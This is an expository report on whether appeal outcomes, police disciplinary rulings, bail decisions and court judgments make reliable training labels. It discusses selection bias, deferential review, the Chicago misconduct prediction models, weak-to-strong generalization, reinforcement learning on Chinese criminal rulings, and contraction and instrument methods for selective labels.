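The most common error the attorneys found over three years, at 31% of the total, was returning a case to the VA's benefits office for unnecessary work. Officials thought some judges did this because they wrongly believed it would help the veteran. The attorneys were therefore often criticizing judges for not deciding a case, whereas the court's criticism was mostly about decisions that judges hadn't explained.

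The accuracy figures were unreliable. One official calculated them, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost its original error data for 2019 and 2020, and when staff reconstructed the data from old memos and emails, the results didn't match the rates the Board had given the auditors.

The page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) lists all four of the report's recommendations as open, with updates through October 2024. The Board rejected the recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this would threaten their independence. But it gave more than one official a role in calculating the accuracy rate, and it began requiring judges to state in writing whether they accept each correction. The judges' replies should eventually show how many known errors still reach veterans.

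Other parts of the system were slower to change. The Board had wanted Caseflow, its case-management software, to calculate the accuracy rate automatically. But a 2025 audit by the VA's inspector general, *VA Can Strengthen Appeals Processing and Tracking by Improving Caseflow Program Management*, found that poor governance of Caseflow was causing problems with its reporting and general functions. In December 2025 a House member introduced the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, which would require the Board to identify what contributes to remands.

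### Which decisions reach an appeal

The Board's attorneys at least read a random sample. Appeals happen only when someone chooses to bring them, which affects what their results mean.

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published an influential theory of how disputes end up in court. Suppose a fired police officer wants to appeal. If both sides expect the officer to win, the department will usually settle to avoid the cost of a hearing. If both expect the officer to lose, the officer will usually give up. In the remaining cases the two sides predict different results, and most of these cases are close. If both sides have the same amount at stake and are equally good at predicting the result, each should win about half of the hearings. This is true whether the department is wrong about 5% of firings or 40%, because the obvious cases are usually settled or dropped before a hearing.

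On this theory, a reversal rate near 50% is almost no evidence of how often an institution is wrong. Rates far from 50% don't refute the theory, because its assumptions often fail. For example, the veterans court's 80% rate includes remands that both sides agreed to. These are a kind of settlement, and the theory is about cases that don't settle.

Many people never weigh their chances of winning an appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that some can't afford a lawyer, and that being detained affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the original ruling was. When an agency wrongly grants a benefit, the claimant has no reason to appeal, and often nobody else is allowed to.

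As with the insurance refusals, decisions that nobody appealed can still be wrong. In the Board's data, errors were about as common in unappealed decisions as in all decisions. The two rates are close partly because unappealed decisions make up more than nine-tenths of the total.

Veterans can also return to the VA with a *supplemental claim*, which adds new evidence. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports 685,669 of these in fiscal year 2025, up from 50,102 in 2019, and about half won the veteran something. Lawyers generally can't take part until after the initial decision, so many first decisions may have been reasonable given the limited evidence the VA had at the time.

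### Upholding a decision without judging it right

The judges in the Michigan parental-rights case could reverse a finding of fact only if it was more than probably wrong. The same kind of rule now applies in veterans' cases to the central question of whether the evidence for and against a claim is about equal. If it is, the VA is supposed to decide in the veteran's favour. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the veterans court should review the Board's answer to that question only for clear error. According to the National Law Review, Justice Thomas reasoned that the question is "about as factual sounding as any question gets".

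A judge on the veterans court who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced must still uphold a refusal if the Board could reasonably have disagreed. A reversal therefore means that the Board's view was clearly wrong. This deference makes "reversed" a more trustworthy label and "affirmed" a less trustworthy one.

### What appeals do to 1,000 decisions

A made-up example illustrates the combined effect of selection and deference. Say an institution makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. People appeal 20 of the wrong decisions and 16 of the right ones. The appeal judges reverse 10 of the wrong decisions and uphold the other 26 appealed decisions.

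| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody appealed** | 180 | 784 | 19% |
| **Upheld on appeal** | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| **Reversed on appeal** | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The reversal rate of 28% (10 out of 36) makes the appeals look more effective than they are. They have lowered the error rate only from 20% to 19%, and 190 of the 990 decisions left standing are still wrong.

This example has only 10 reversals, all of them correct labels. If a developer labels every other decision as proper, the false-approval rate is 95%. The decisions that judges upheld are wrong twice as often as those that nobody appealed. People were fairly good at choosing what to appeal, so a high share of the appealed decisions were wrong, and the judges reversed only half of those. A developer who gave upheld decisions extra weight because a higher authority had checked them would be favoring some of the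 least accurate labels.

Better judges would not help much here. If they had reversed all 20 of the wrong decisions that people appealed, 180 of the remaining 980 decisions would still be wrong, or 18%. If people had instead appealed all 200 wrong decisions and the judges had reversed only half of them, 100 of the remaining 900 would be wrong, or 11%.

### Police discipline in arbitration

In many American cities, an officer punished by the police chief can appeal to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the city and the police union usually choose together. *Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) examines 624 of these rulings from 2006 to 2020, covering at least 28 states. The arbitrators reduced or overturned the punishment in 327 cases, or 52%. They ordered departments to rehire 46% of the 333 officers who appealed their firing, and they cut suspensions by about half on average. The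 sample leaves out confidential rulings, but its two sources, a commercial database and a Minnesota state database, gave similar results.

A reduced punishment often leaves the finding of misconduct in place. In 2016 Seattle's police chief fired Officer Adley Shepherd for punching a handcuffed woman and fracturing her eye socket. The arbitrator agreed that he had broken the force policy but considered firing too severe, and replaced it with a 15-day suspension. (A judge later overturned the arbitrator's ruling, which is very unusual.) In Rushin's data, arbitrators most often reduced a punishment because they considered it excessive. Fewer rejected the evidence, and a procedural flaw was the main reason in only 42 of the 327 cases. A developer who recorded all 327 as "officer did nothing wrong" would create many approvals that the arbitrators never gave.

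Priest and Klein's theory offers one explanation for why officers win about half the time, and some of the evidence fits it. In Philadelphia, the two sides settled 75 of 169 disciplinary cases before a hearing. A Washington Post investigation of 37 agencies found that 24% of all fired officers got their jobs back on appeal. This is well below 46%, probably because it includes officers who never went to arbitration.

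Arbitrators may also have a motive to compromise. Typically the two sides take turns striking names from a list until one is left, so an arbitrator who often favours one side risks losing work. Or the departments may investigate badly and send inexperienced lawyers. Rushin doesn't claim to settle the matter, but Minnesota's reform might help. In 2020 the state began assigning arbitrators to police cases from a rotating panel. If arbitrators were compromising in order to be chosen again, reductions should become less common there.

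In these hearings, the arbitrator usually reviews the evidence afresh, which in principle produces a better label than deferential review. But only the punished officer can appeal, and the arbitrator can't impose a harsher punishment than the department did. If a department wrongly clears an officer, the case never reaches an arbitrator.

Suppose 1,000 officers face allegations and 200 of them did break policy. The department faults 50 officers, 40 of them correctly, so it has made 160 false approvals and 10 false rejections, or 170 mistakes in total. If all 50 officers appealed to a perfect arbitrator, the 10 who had done nothing wrong would be cleared and the other 160 mistakes would remain. If the arbitrator instead picked half of the 50 at random, an average of 5 innocent officers and 20 guilty ones would be cleared, and the number of mistakes would rise to 185. Real arbitrators presumably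 do better than chance, but without an independent judgment of the same cases we can't tell how much better.

Courts rarely provide that judgment. *Police Arbitration and the Public Interest* notes that arbitrators can exclude incriminating evidence under the labour contract, and that Supreme Court doctrine limits judges' power to overturn arbitrators' rulings, even those that seem repugnant to justice.

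### When appeal verdicts make good labels

Appeal verdicts are most useful as labels when nearly every kind of decision can reach an appeal, including those in someone's favour. Making appeals automatic or letting both sides appeal would achieve this. The appeal body also needs to decide the original question afresh, with access to the evidence, so that "affirmed" means it reached the same answer.

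An overloaded agency doesn't have time for fresh review, but outside judges may. A judge at the Board has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus (2018) write that federal judges can give a claim the kind of attention that such agencies can't. They acknowledge that influential studies have found that this review costs more than it is worth, but they think those studies leave out part of its value.

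Finally, the people deciding the appeal should have nothing to gain from either answer. Police arbitrators may want both sides to hire them again, and the Board's attorneys worked for the agency whose accuracy they were measuring. Outsiders may know less about the subject, so Ho, Marcus and Ray want reviewers with both experience in the field and independent judgment.

When an appeal system falls short of these conditions, its results can still help locate problems. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest looking for judges, issues or case types with unusually many remands. The Board did this in 2017 for one kind of disability rating and then trained its judges to handle those cases differently. But institutions don't necessarily learn from being corrected. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that the reasons for remands stayed largely the same from year to year, and that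 remands had done little to change how its judges decided cases.

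## What have models trained on institutional verdicts learned?

The most detailed evidence comes from Chicago. A court-enforced agreement with the state requires the city's police department to identify officers at high risk of misconduct, and Stoddard and colleagues helped the department build a system that does this. They also trained similar models for research and tried to find out whether these predicted misconduct or the habits of the people who investigate it.

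### Predicting sustained complaints in Chicago

The data cover 113,768 officer-years, one per officer per year, from 2010 to 2018. The model received up to five years of an officer's history, including complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. Its main task was to predict whether the officer would do something on duty in the next two years that led to a sustained complaint. This was true for 1.9% of officer-years. Investigators sustained only 3.1% of on-duty complaints, so an officer who received a dozen complaints could still be labeled as having committed no misconduct.

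The researchers used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small sets of decision rules, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. They scored every officer with models trained only on other officers. Given one officer who later had a sustained complaint and one who didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier 75% of the time. Of the officers in the top 1% of predicted risk, 12.3% later had a sustained complaint, more than six times the average. But the top 5% included only 22% of all the officers who later had one. A much simpler rule, ranking officers by their complaints over the past two years, found 16%.

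### Misconduct or clout?

These figures measure how well the model predicts rulings. Stoddard and colleagues worried that investigators might be lenient with officers who had "clout", meaning influence in the department or city government. If clout were easier to predict from the records than misconduct, the model would learn the investigators' error and rate well-connected officers as safe.

To test this, the researchers used a change in the rulings themselves. From 2017, investigators sustained a much larger share of on-duty complaints. The city had released video of an officer killing a teenager, Laquan McDonald, and reforms followed. Officers began wearing body cameras in mid-2016, and the city overhauled its civilian investigation agency a year later. Complaints, force reports and police shootings fell over the same period, so the researchers think investigators were catching more of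 the misconduct and not that officers were committing more. (They assume that investigators don't sustain false complaints. If investigators had started to fault innocent officers, the figures could look much the same.)

An "early" model was trained on outcomes up to 2016 and a "late" model on outcomes from then on. Each model flagged the 2% of officers it rated riskiest in 2017, or 247 people.

| Flagged by | Officers | Had a sustained on-duty complaint in the next two years |
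|---|---|---|
| Both models | 66 | 27.3% |
| Late model only | 181 | 22.1% |
| Early model only | 181 | 6.1% |
| Neither | 11,885 | 2.4% |

Across the whole department, 2.9% of officers went on to have a sustained complaint. The rate was twice as high among officers whom only the early model flagged, so that model had learned something. But this amounts to about 11 officers, and a random choice would have found about five. The late model flagged about 40 officers who went on to have a sustained complaint and whom the early model had missed.

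The early model might have done worse because it was older. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with off-duty complaints, counting every complaint, sustained or not, so that the labels didn't depend on a ruling. The gap between the early and late models was much smaller than for on-duty misconduct. Of the officers flagged by the early off-duty model, 21.9% had a later complaint, compared with 25.9% for the late one. For on-duty misconduct, the figures were 11.7% and 23.5%.

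The late data also contained more sustained complaints. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers randomly relabelled some of the officers with sustained complaints in the late data as having none. Models trained on the relabelled data still beat the early model, even when the share of officers with a sustained complaint had fallen from 2.6% to 0.25%, below the early data's 1.4%.

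This second check is also evidence about the kind of mistakes investigators made before 2017. If they had missed misconduct at random, the early data should have been about as useful as late data with sustained complaints removed at random. The early data were less useful, which suggests that investigators missed some kinds of cases more often than others. Another possibility is that body cameras changed which kinds of misconduct investigators could prove.

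The test's biggest weakness is that its outcome is also a verdict, made later by the same system. The late model was trained on rulings made under the new regime and then tested on more of them, so it would have beaten the early model whether the new rulings were more accurate or just different.

A bias that survived the reforms would make both models appear accurate. Suppose investigators protected the same well-connected officers before and after 2017. Both models would give those officers low scores, few of them would later have a sustained complaint, and the test would count the predictions as correct. The experiment is good evidence against the extreme theory that the early verdicts reflected only a kind of clout that the reforms removed, but it doesn't show how much clout remained. Stoddard and colleagues conclude that measurement error is "a concern but not a fatal one", which seems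 fair if the department uses the scores to decide who gets extra training, but riskier if it uses a low score to clear someone.

Their check for racial bias has a similar weakness. The off-duty model flagged 3.6% of Black officers and 1.4% of white officers, and about a quarter of the flagged officers in each group had a later complaint. A model will pass this test whenever its predictions match the complaints, even if people are quicker to complain about Black officers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily rule this out. Investigators sustained off-duty complaints against flagged Black and white officers at nearly the same rate (28.3% and 28.9%), but that comparison again relies on the investigators' decisions.

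### What the unsustained complaints reveal

Past verdicts can also be inputs to a model. Stoddard and colleagues built one model that used only an officer's past complaints and another that used only the sustained ones. When each flagged 5% of officers, the first found 16.1% of those who later had a sustained on-duty complaint and the second found 8.6%. Flagging 5% of officers at random would find about 5% of that group, so using only sustained complaints cut the model's advantage over chance from about 11 percentage points to less than 4. The researchers found the same pattern in public data from New York.

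A simpler comparison gave a similar result. Among Chicago officers with a sustained complaint in the past five years, 3.2% had a sustained on-duty complaint in the next two years. The rate was 4.9% among an equally large group of officers with the most complaints of any kind. In New York, the rates were 7.5% and 10.8%.

Complaint counts would predict sustained complaints even if investigators ruled at random, so their predictive power doesn't show that many of the unsustained complaints were true, though some probably were. An officer who receives ten complaints, each with a 3.1% chance of being sustained, has a 27% chance of having at least one sustained. Officers who received many complaints in the past will probably receive many in the future, and some of them may just be doing more police work.

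The researchers checked for this last possibility. An officer's assignment and activity, such as arrests and stops, explained 41% of the variation in on-duty risk scores. After they removed that part, the model still flagged 72% of the same officers. Where the original and adjusted scores disagreed, the original ones were more accurate.

Lawsuits are better evidence because police investigators don't decide them. Stoddard and colleagues cite Rozema and Schanzenbach's earlier finding that civilian allegations, including those nobody investigated, predict later litigation. High-risk officers also kept attracting more complaints after moving to a new district, so their old beat was probably not the main cause. Lawsuits are still flawed labels, since a city may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it.

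Training on the rulings also added little. A model trained to predict all on-duty complaints found 20.8% of the officers who would have a sustained complaint, compared with 22.2% for the model trained on sustained complaints. A developer might still prefer the second model, because its scores depend less on how active an officer is.

Other police models have used broader labels. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes early intervention systems that identify the officers most at risk of an "adverse incident", such as unjustified force, in the next year. The number of officers identified depends on how many the department can help.

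These systems can go wrong because a department may take a long time to rule that an incident was unjustified. If a developer trains a model on the finished file, the inputs may include a case status that nobody entered until the ruling. The model will then appear to predict verdicts that it is taking from the file, and it will lose this ability on new cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest checking which inputs the model relies on most, since a case status near the top of the list would reveal the problem. This check would not detect verdicts that were wrong.

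### Can a model beat the judges it copies?

A model trained only on people's decisions can sometimes make better decisions than they do. Psychologists call this *judgmental bootstrapping*. Roughly speaking,

decision = consistent response to the recorded facts + private information + noise

The noise includes things like mood, which vary from day to day and have nothing to do with the case. A model given only the recorded facts can't reproduce the noise, so it returns what the judge would usually decide. It also loses anything useful the judge noticed that isn't in the data. The model will do better than the judge if the noise did more harm than this private information did good. The model keeps any consistent bias in the judge's decisions.

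A large study of bail decisions in New York City tested this. State law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to return to court. The researchers trained one model to predict which defendants judges would jail, without data on what the defendants did afterwards. They trained a second model on whether released defendants failed to appear.

To compare the models with real judges, the researchers started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges. Each model chose additional defendants to jail from this group. Everyone in the group had been free, so the researchers knew who had failed to appear and didn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

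Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the model of the judges had jailed the same number of extra defendants, it would have cut failures to appear by 13.4%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only an extra 4.7% of defendants.

When the researchers trained a separate model on each judge with at least 5,000 cases, these models also beat the real judges, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from pooling the opinions of many judges. The researchers found a similar advantage in data on felony defendants from 40 large American counties. Whatever the judges noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's demeanour, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

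The model trained to copy the judges achieved only about half the improvement of the model trained on outcomes. The judges consistently misjudged some kinds of defendant, and the model that copied them did too, so achieving the other half required data on who came back to court. A developer working with use-of-force rulings has no similar outcome to train on.

Some of what judges do consistently has a doubtful connection to the law. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict jailing decisions using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Some of this effect may not be a mistake, because a face also shows a person's age, which may be related to risk. But a model trained to predict the judges' decisions with access to the photographs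 would learn the whole effect, including any part that is a mistake.

Bootstrapping can also make an institution's mistakes more frequent. If one kind of search is always improper but supervisors approve it 90% of the time, a model that returns the most likely verdict will approve every such search, including the 10% that supervisors would have caught.

The developer could do better by ranking cases instead. If supervisors reject 10% of these searches but only 1% of all others, the improper ones will be at the top of a list ordered by predicted chance of rejection. A ranking can therefore work even when reviewers are very lenient, as long as they reject improper acts more often than proper ones. New York's stop supervisors rejected improper stops barely more often than proper ones.

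It isn't always clear what would count as beating the institution. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a popular language model the same materials that human judges had received in experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. In this respect it closely resembled students who had also taken part in the experiments, and few people would want students deciding cases. *Judge AI* asks whether the model was a better or worse judge, which depends on whether the judges' departures from precedent were errors or good judgment. Nobody had trained the model to copy these judges, so the experiment doesn't test bootstrapping.

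### Strong students of weak supervisors

AI researchers have studied a similar question, called *weak-to-strong generalization*, by training a capable model (the student) on labels from a less capable one (the supervisor). Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the student can become more accurate than its supervisor. This gave reason to hope that a system trained on flawed human judgments could do better than the humans who made them.

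Later work has been more cautious. According to the summary in *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones. The students inherit the supervisor's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the right answer however much data it has. Mixing in a second biased source doesn't generally fix this.

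Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of which mistakes a student inherits. It covers students that are linear, meaning that their predictions are weighted sums of fixed features. Divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't. In the simplest case, measured in average squared error,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

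student's error = representable part + *A*

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits the representable part in full and filters out the rest. It beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the larger part of their mistakes, and 6 if it can.

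If reviewers are lenient towards one police district, a simple model with no information that indicates the district can't represent this mistake, so it will average the leniency over all districts. A large language model that reads the whole case file can presumably represent almost any habit that reviewers have. If the theory extends to such models, which Li and Cai don't prove, more capable models would be better at copying mistakes that follow a pattern.

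Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the correct answers differ, but each of two supervisors answers every question the same way in both worlds. In the first world, a student trained on supervisor 1 has an average squared error of 4.25, which is worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so training helps. A developer can't determine which world they are in from unlabelled data, however much they have. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not what errors they share.

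However, a fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. This helps a developer who can get a few hundred reliable judgments but not a few hundred thousand.

### Rewarding language models for matching rulings

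Kang and colleagues trained language models on Chinese criminal rulings. They began by having a larger model write a step-by-step explanation for each of about 240,000 cases and training smaller models to imitate these explanations. The larger model was given the court's ruling in each case, so if a ruling was wrong, the smaller models learned an argument for it as well as the result.

They then applied reinforcement learning to another 9,691 cases. Three-quarters of the weight in the reward went to giving a properly formatted answer that matched the court's statutes, charges and prison term. The rest went to including every step of the reasoning and keeping the steps consistent. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on cases kept out of training:

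| Agreement with the court | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Charges | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Prison term | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The prison-term score uses the same formula as the reward. A model whose proposed terms were always 29% away from the court's would score 0.42, and one always 20% away would score 0.55. Reinforcement learning therefore brought the model's proposed terms noticeably closer to the sentences courts impose.

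The consistency part of the reward also favours prison terms that are typical for their charge in the training data, so a model can lose reward for an unusual sentence even when the facts justify it. Removing this part lowered a smaller model's prison-term score from 0.54 to 0.48. This shows that knowing the usual sentence helps to predict the next one, which would be true even if the usual sentence were unfair.

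The prison-term formula divides by the length of the court's sentence, so as written it can't score a case in which the court imposed no prison term. An acquittal also has no charge to match. A system trained this way therefore gets little practice at recognizing when a defendant should go free, since it mostly practices identifying the crime and setting the prison term.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the court documents may contain historical biases, but their main results can't show whether the model inherited them. Those results measure agreement with rulings, both on their own test cases and on two outside benchmarks that also consist of rulings. Three legal experts also rated the model's reasoning in 800 cases, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the automatic scores (between 0.64 and 0.72). But the experts assessed steps in the model's argument, not whether the court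 had decided the case correctly.

Other projects report similar gains. *LegalΔ* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's written reasoning more informative about the answer. Kang and colleagues applied this method to a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.48 on prison terms, compared with 0.39 after imitation alone and 0.54 with their own method. *LegalEvolver* rewards a model both for matching the court and for meeting written grading criteria. Removing the criteria-based rewards lowered its scores by 1.6 points on average. But reinforcement learning doesn't always help. *ReGal*, which used feedback from another AI model on Indian cases, did worse than ordinary supervised training.

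*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses AI agents in the role of lawyers to counter a bias towards guilty verdicts in model predictions. Such a bias could come from the courts, from the selection of cases in the dataset or from the model, and each source might need a different remedy.

Academic peer review is another large source of verdicts. *REMOR* (2025) trained a model to write reviews using 16,800 human reviews from a leading machine-learning conference, then used reinforcement learning to match what people like in a review. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a reward for agreeing with human reviewers' scores. In the second stage of training, this reward counts half as much as a reward for the review's quality, as judged by another language model. These rewards encourage a model to sound like a good reviewer or to score papers as reviewers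 do. They don't reward it for predicting whether the conference accepted a paper, and they wouldn't show whether the human reviewers had misjudged it.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal rules into formal logic and rewarding a model when a program verifies its reasoning against them, without using rulings at all. Legal commentary and worked examples would serve as tests. A court's habitual mistakes would not enter the reward unless the commentary repeated them. The approach should suit rules with definite conditions, such as a filing deadline or a tax threshold, but it would be much harder to apply to an open-ended standard, such as whether an officer's force was reasonable.

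## What can selective-labels methods recover?

Bail has become the standard test case for methods that deal with selective labels. A court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases that person at the bail hearing, so its records can't show what jailed defendants would have done.

Selective-labels methods are designed to make up for missing labels, and they work fairly well for bail. But nearly all of them assume that the labels already in the data are true, so a developer who applied one to thousands of police rulings would probably be assuming that those rulings were correct.

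Much of the evidence comes from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which also trained a model to copy the judges, studied 758,027 defendants arrested there between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The data have no outcome for the 26.4% who were not released.

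### Why reweighting the released defendants fails

A model trained on released defendants learns how likely people with a given record are to miss court if a judge was willing to release them, rather than how likely all people with that record are to miss court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, write the first probability as P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) and the second as P(Y = 1 | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts, and D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant.

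The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give some cases more weight. If judges release a quarter of defendants with a certain record, each released defendant counts four times, once for themselves and once for each of three jailed defendants. This works if the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones.

Released and jailed defendants with identical files may still differ, because judges see things that the file leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges can see gang tattoos, know that a certain tattoo predicts trouble, and never release a young defendant who has it. Suppose that 100 young defendants have identical files, and 40 of them have the tattoo. Half of those 40 would miss court if released, compared with a tenth of the other 60. Judges release the 60, and six miss court. Reweighting therefore gives an estimate of 10 failures per 100,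 but 26 would miss court if all 100 were released. A larger dataset would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Reweighting can fail even when the file contains everything the judge knew. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges release nobody with a certain kind of record, reweighting has no released defendants with that record to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this is typical of selective labels, because the outcomes of the cases people find easiest to reject never enter the data.

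In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) tested reweighting on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on a hidden factor, then deleted the outcomes of the applications these officers turned down. Models trained with reweighting were about as accurate as models trained with no correction.

### Contraction

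*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced *contraction*, a method that compares a model with human judges without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. It relies instead on working out what would have happened if released defendants had been jailed, which is easy because someone in jail can't skip court.

The analyst starts with the most lenient judge and has the model rank the people released by that judge from riskiest to safest. The analyst then treats the riskiest as if they had been jailed, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. Finally, the analyst counts how many of the remaining people failed to appear in court and compares this with the stricter judge's count.

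Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants and releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The model picks the 10 it considers riskiest, and the records show that 7 of those 10 did fail. That leaves 80 people free and 11 failures. A stricter judge who saw 100 similar defendants also released 80 (all these numbers are made up):

| | Released | Failures per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
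| Lenient judge, then 10 more jailed at random | 80 | 16 |
| Lenient judge, then 10 more jailed by the model | 80 | 11 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 14 |

The stricter judge did better than chance but worse than the model. The table shows failures per 100 defendants seen, rather than per person released, so that every row covers the same number of people.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges saw similar defendants, so cases must be assigned randomly or nearly so. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the most lenient one needs a large enough caseload for the counts to be reliable. In this example, the method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, because it never adds defendants to the group that was released.

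The 11 failures also depend partly on the lenient judge's decisions. That judge had already jailed 10 people, and the model might have released some of them. If the judge was unusually good at spotting risks that the file doesn't show, the judge's skill makes the model look better than it is.

Contraction needs several decision-makers. If a single model with a fixed cut-off decides every case, as in the retraining loop that Valdrighi and colleagues studied, there is not another, more lenient decision-maker to supply the missing outcomes. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) proves for a simplified case that a lender who wants the best long-run average return should always keep some chance of accepting an applicant, however badly earlier applicants did.

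### What the bail study found

In New York, whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day hears the case. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. They found 577 such groups with at least five judges, averaging about 900 cases per group. Within these groups, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants on average.

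The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth had 9.9% fewer failures to appear after jailing an extra 6.6%. If the model trained on outcomes had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, failures would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only an extra 2.8%. Averaged over all four stricter groups, the model needed to jail about half as many extra people as the judges did for the same reduction in failures.

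The judges did worse because they ranked defendants badly. The second fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so the judges weren't picking out the safe ones.

The researchers also checked whether the most lenient judges were especially skilled at choosing whom to release. If they were, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar files whom stricter judges released. A model trained only on defendants the lenient judges released would then have underestimated failures among those the stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right on average for each group of stricter judges, which is decent evidence that the improvement came from the model.

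The study's most striking results are less secure. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the model made every decision, it could cut failures by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail 42.0% fewer people with the same number of failures. Both results require releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, an assumption that fails in the tattoo example.

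"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also tests the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. Under that assumption, the model keeps 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which leaves reductions of about 14% and 19%. Most of the reduction in missed court dates came from jailing risky people the judges had released, whose outcomes are known. So hidden information might shrink the gains a lot, but it probably can't eliminate them.

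Judges may care about things besides court attendance, such as preventing crime. At the judges' own release rate, the same model would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%. In the study's national data, a model could have reduced missed court dates and re-arrests together by 18.8% without jailing more people.

All these estimates assume that judges would follow the model's recommendations, but in practice judges often overrule algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops ways to measure, when some outcomes are missing, whether overruling an algorithm makes decisions more accurate.

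### Treating leniency as an instrument

Economists call the assignment of judges an *instrument*, meaning something that affects who gets released but has no other connection to how defendants behave. Chen and colleagues list three conditions for using an instrument. Judges must differ in whom they release, their assignment must be unrelated to anything hidden about the defendant, and the judge may affect whether an outcome appears in the data but not the outcome itself.

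In the earlier example, moving from the stricter judge to the lenient one adds 10 released defendants and 4 failures:

(18 − 14) / (90 − 80) = 40%

If the lenient judge released everyone the stricter one would have released plus 10 others, then 40% of those 10 failed to appear. This is the failure rate among *marginal* defendants, whose release depends on which judge they get. It helps in deciding whether judges should be a little stricter or more lenient, but it doesn't give the rate for all defendants.

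Chen and colleagues show when the same ratio does give the overall rate. Among people with identical files, how much the choice of judge affects someone's chance of release must be uncorrelated with that person's risk. This condition holds if the file contains everything that predicts the outcome. It fails if, for example, the choice of judge matters most for borderline defendants and those defendants are riskier than average.

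The condition fails in this example. An overall rate of 40% would mean that 40 of 100 defendants would miss court. The lenient judge released 90 people, of whom 18 missed court, so even if the other 10 had all missed court too, the total would be only 28. Chen and colleagues conclude that the condition is often too strong to rely on.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

No judge releases everyone, which would leave no outcomes missing, but researchers can estimate how many people would miss court in that case by extending the trend across real judges. In the example, 17.5% of the people the stricter judge released failed to appear (14 of 80), compared with 20% for the lenient judge (18 of 90). A straight line through these points reaches 22.5% at a release rate of 100%. That would mean about 4 or 5 of the 10 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court.

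*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this approach to measure discrimination by a bail algorithm, defined as different treatment of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way after release. With complete data, an analyst could group defendants by behaviour and compare how the algorithm treats each race within a group. With selective labels, the analyst has to estimate two numbers for each race: the share of defendants who would miss court or be re-arrested if everyone were released, and the share who would do so and whom the algorithm would release.

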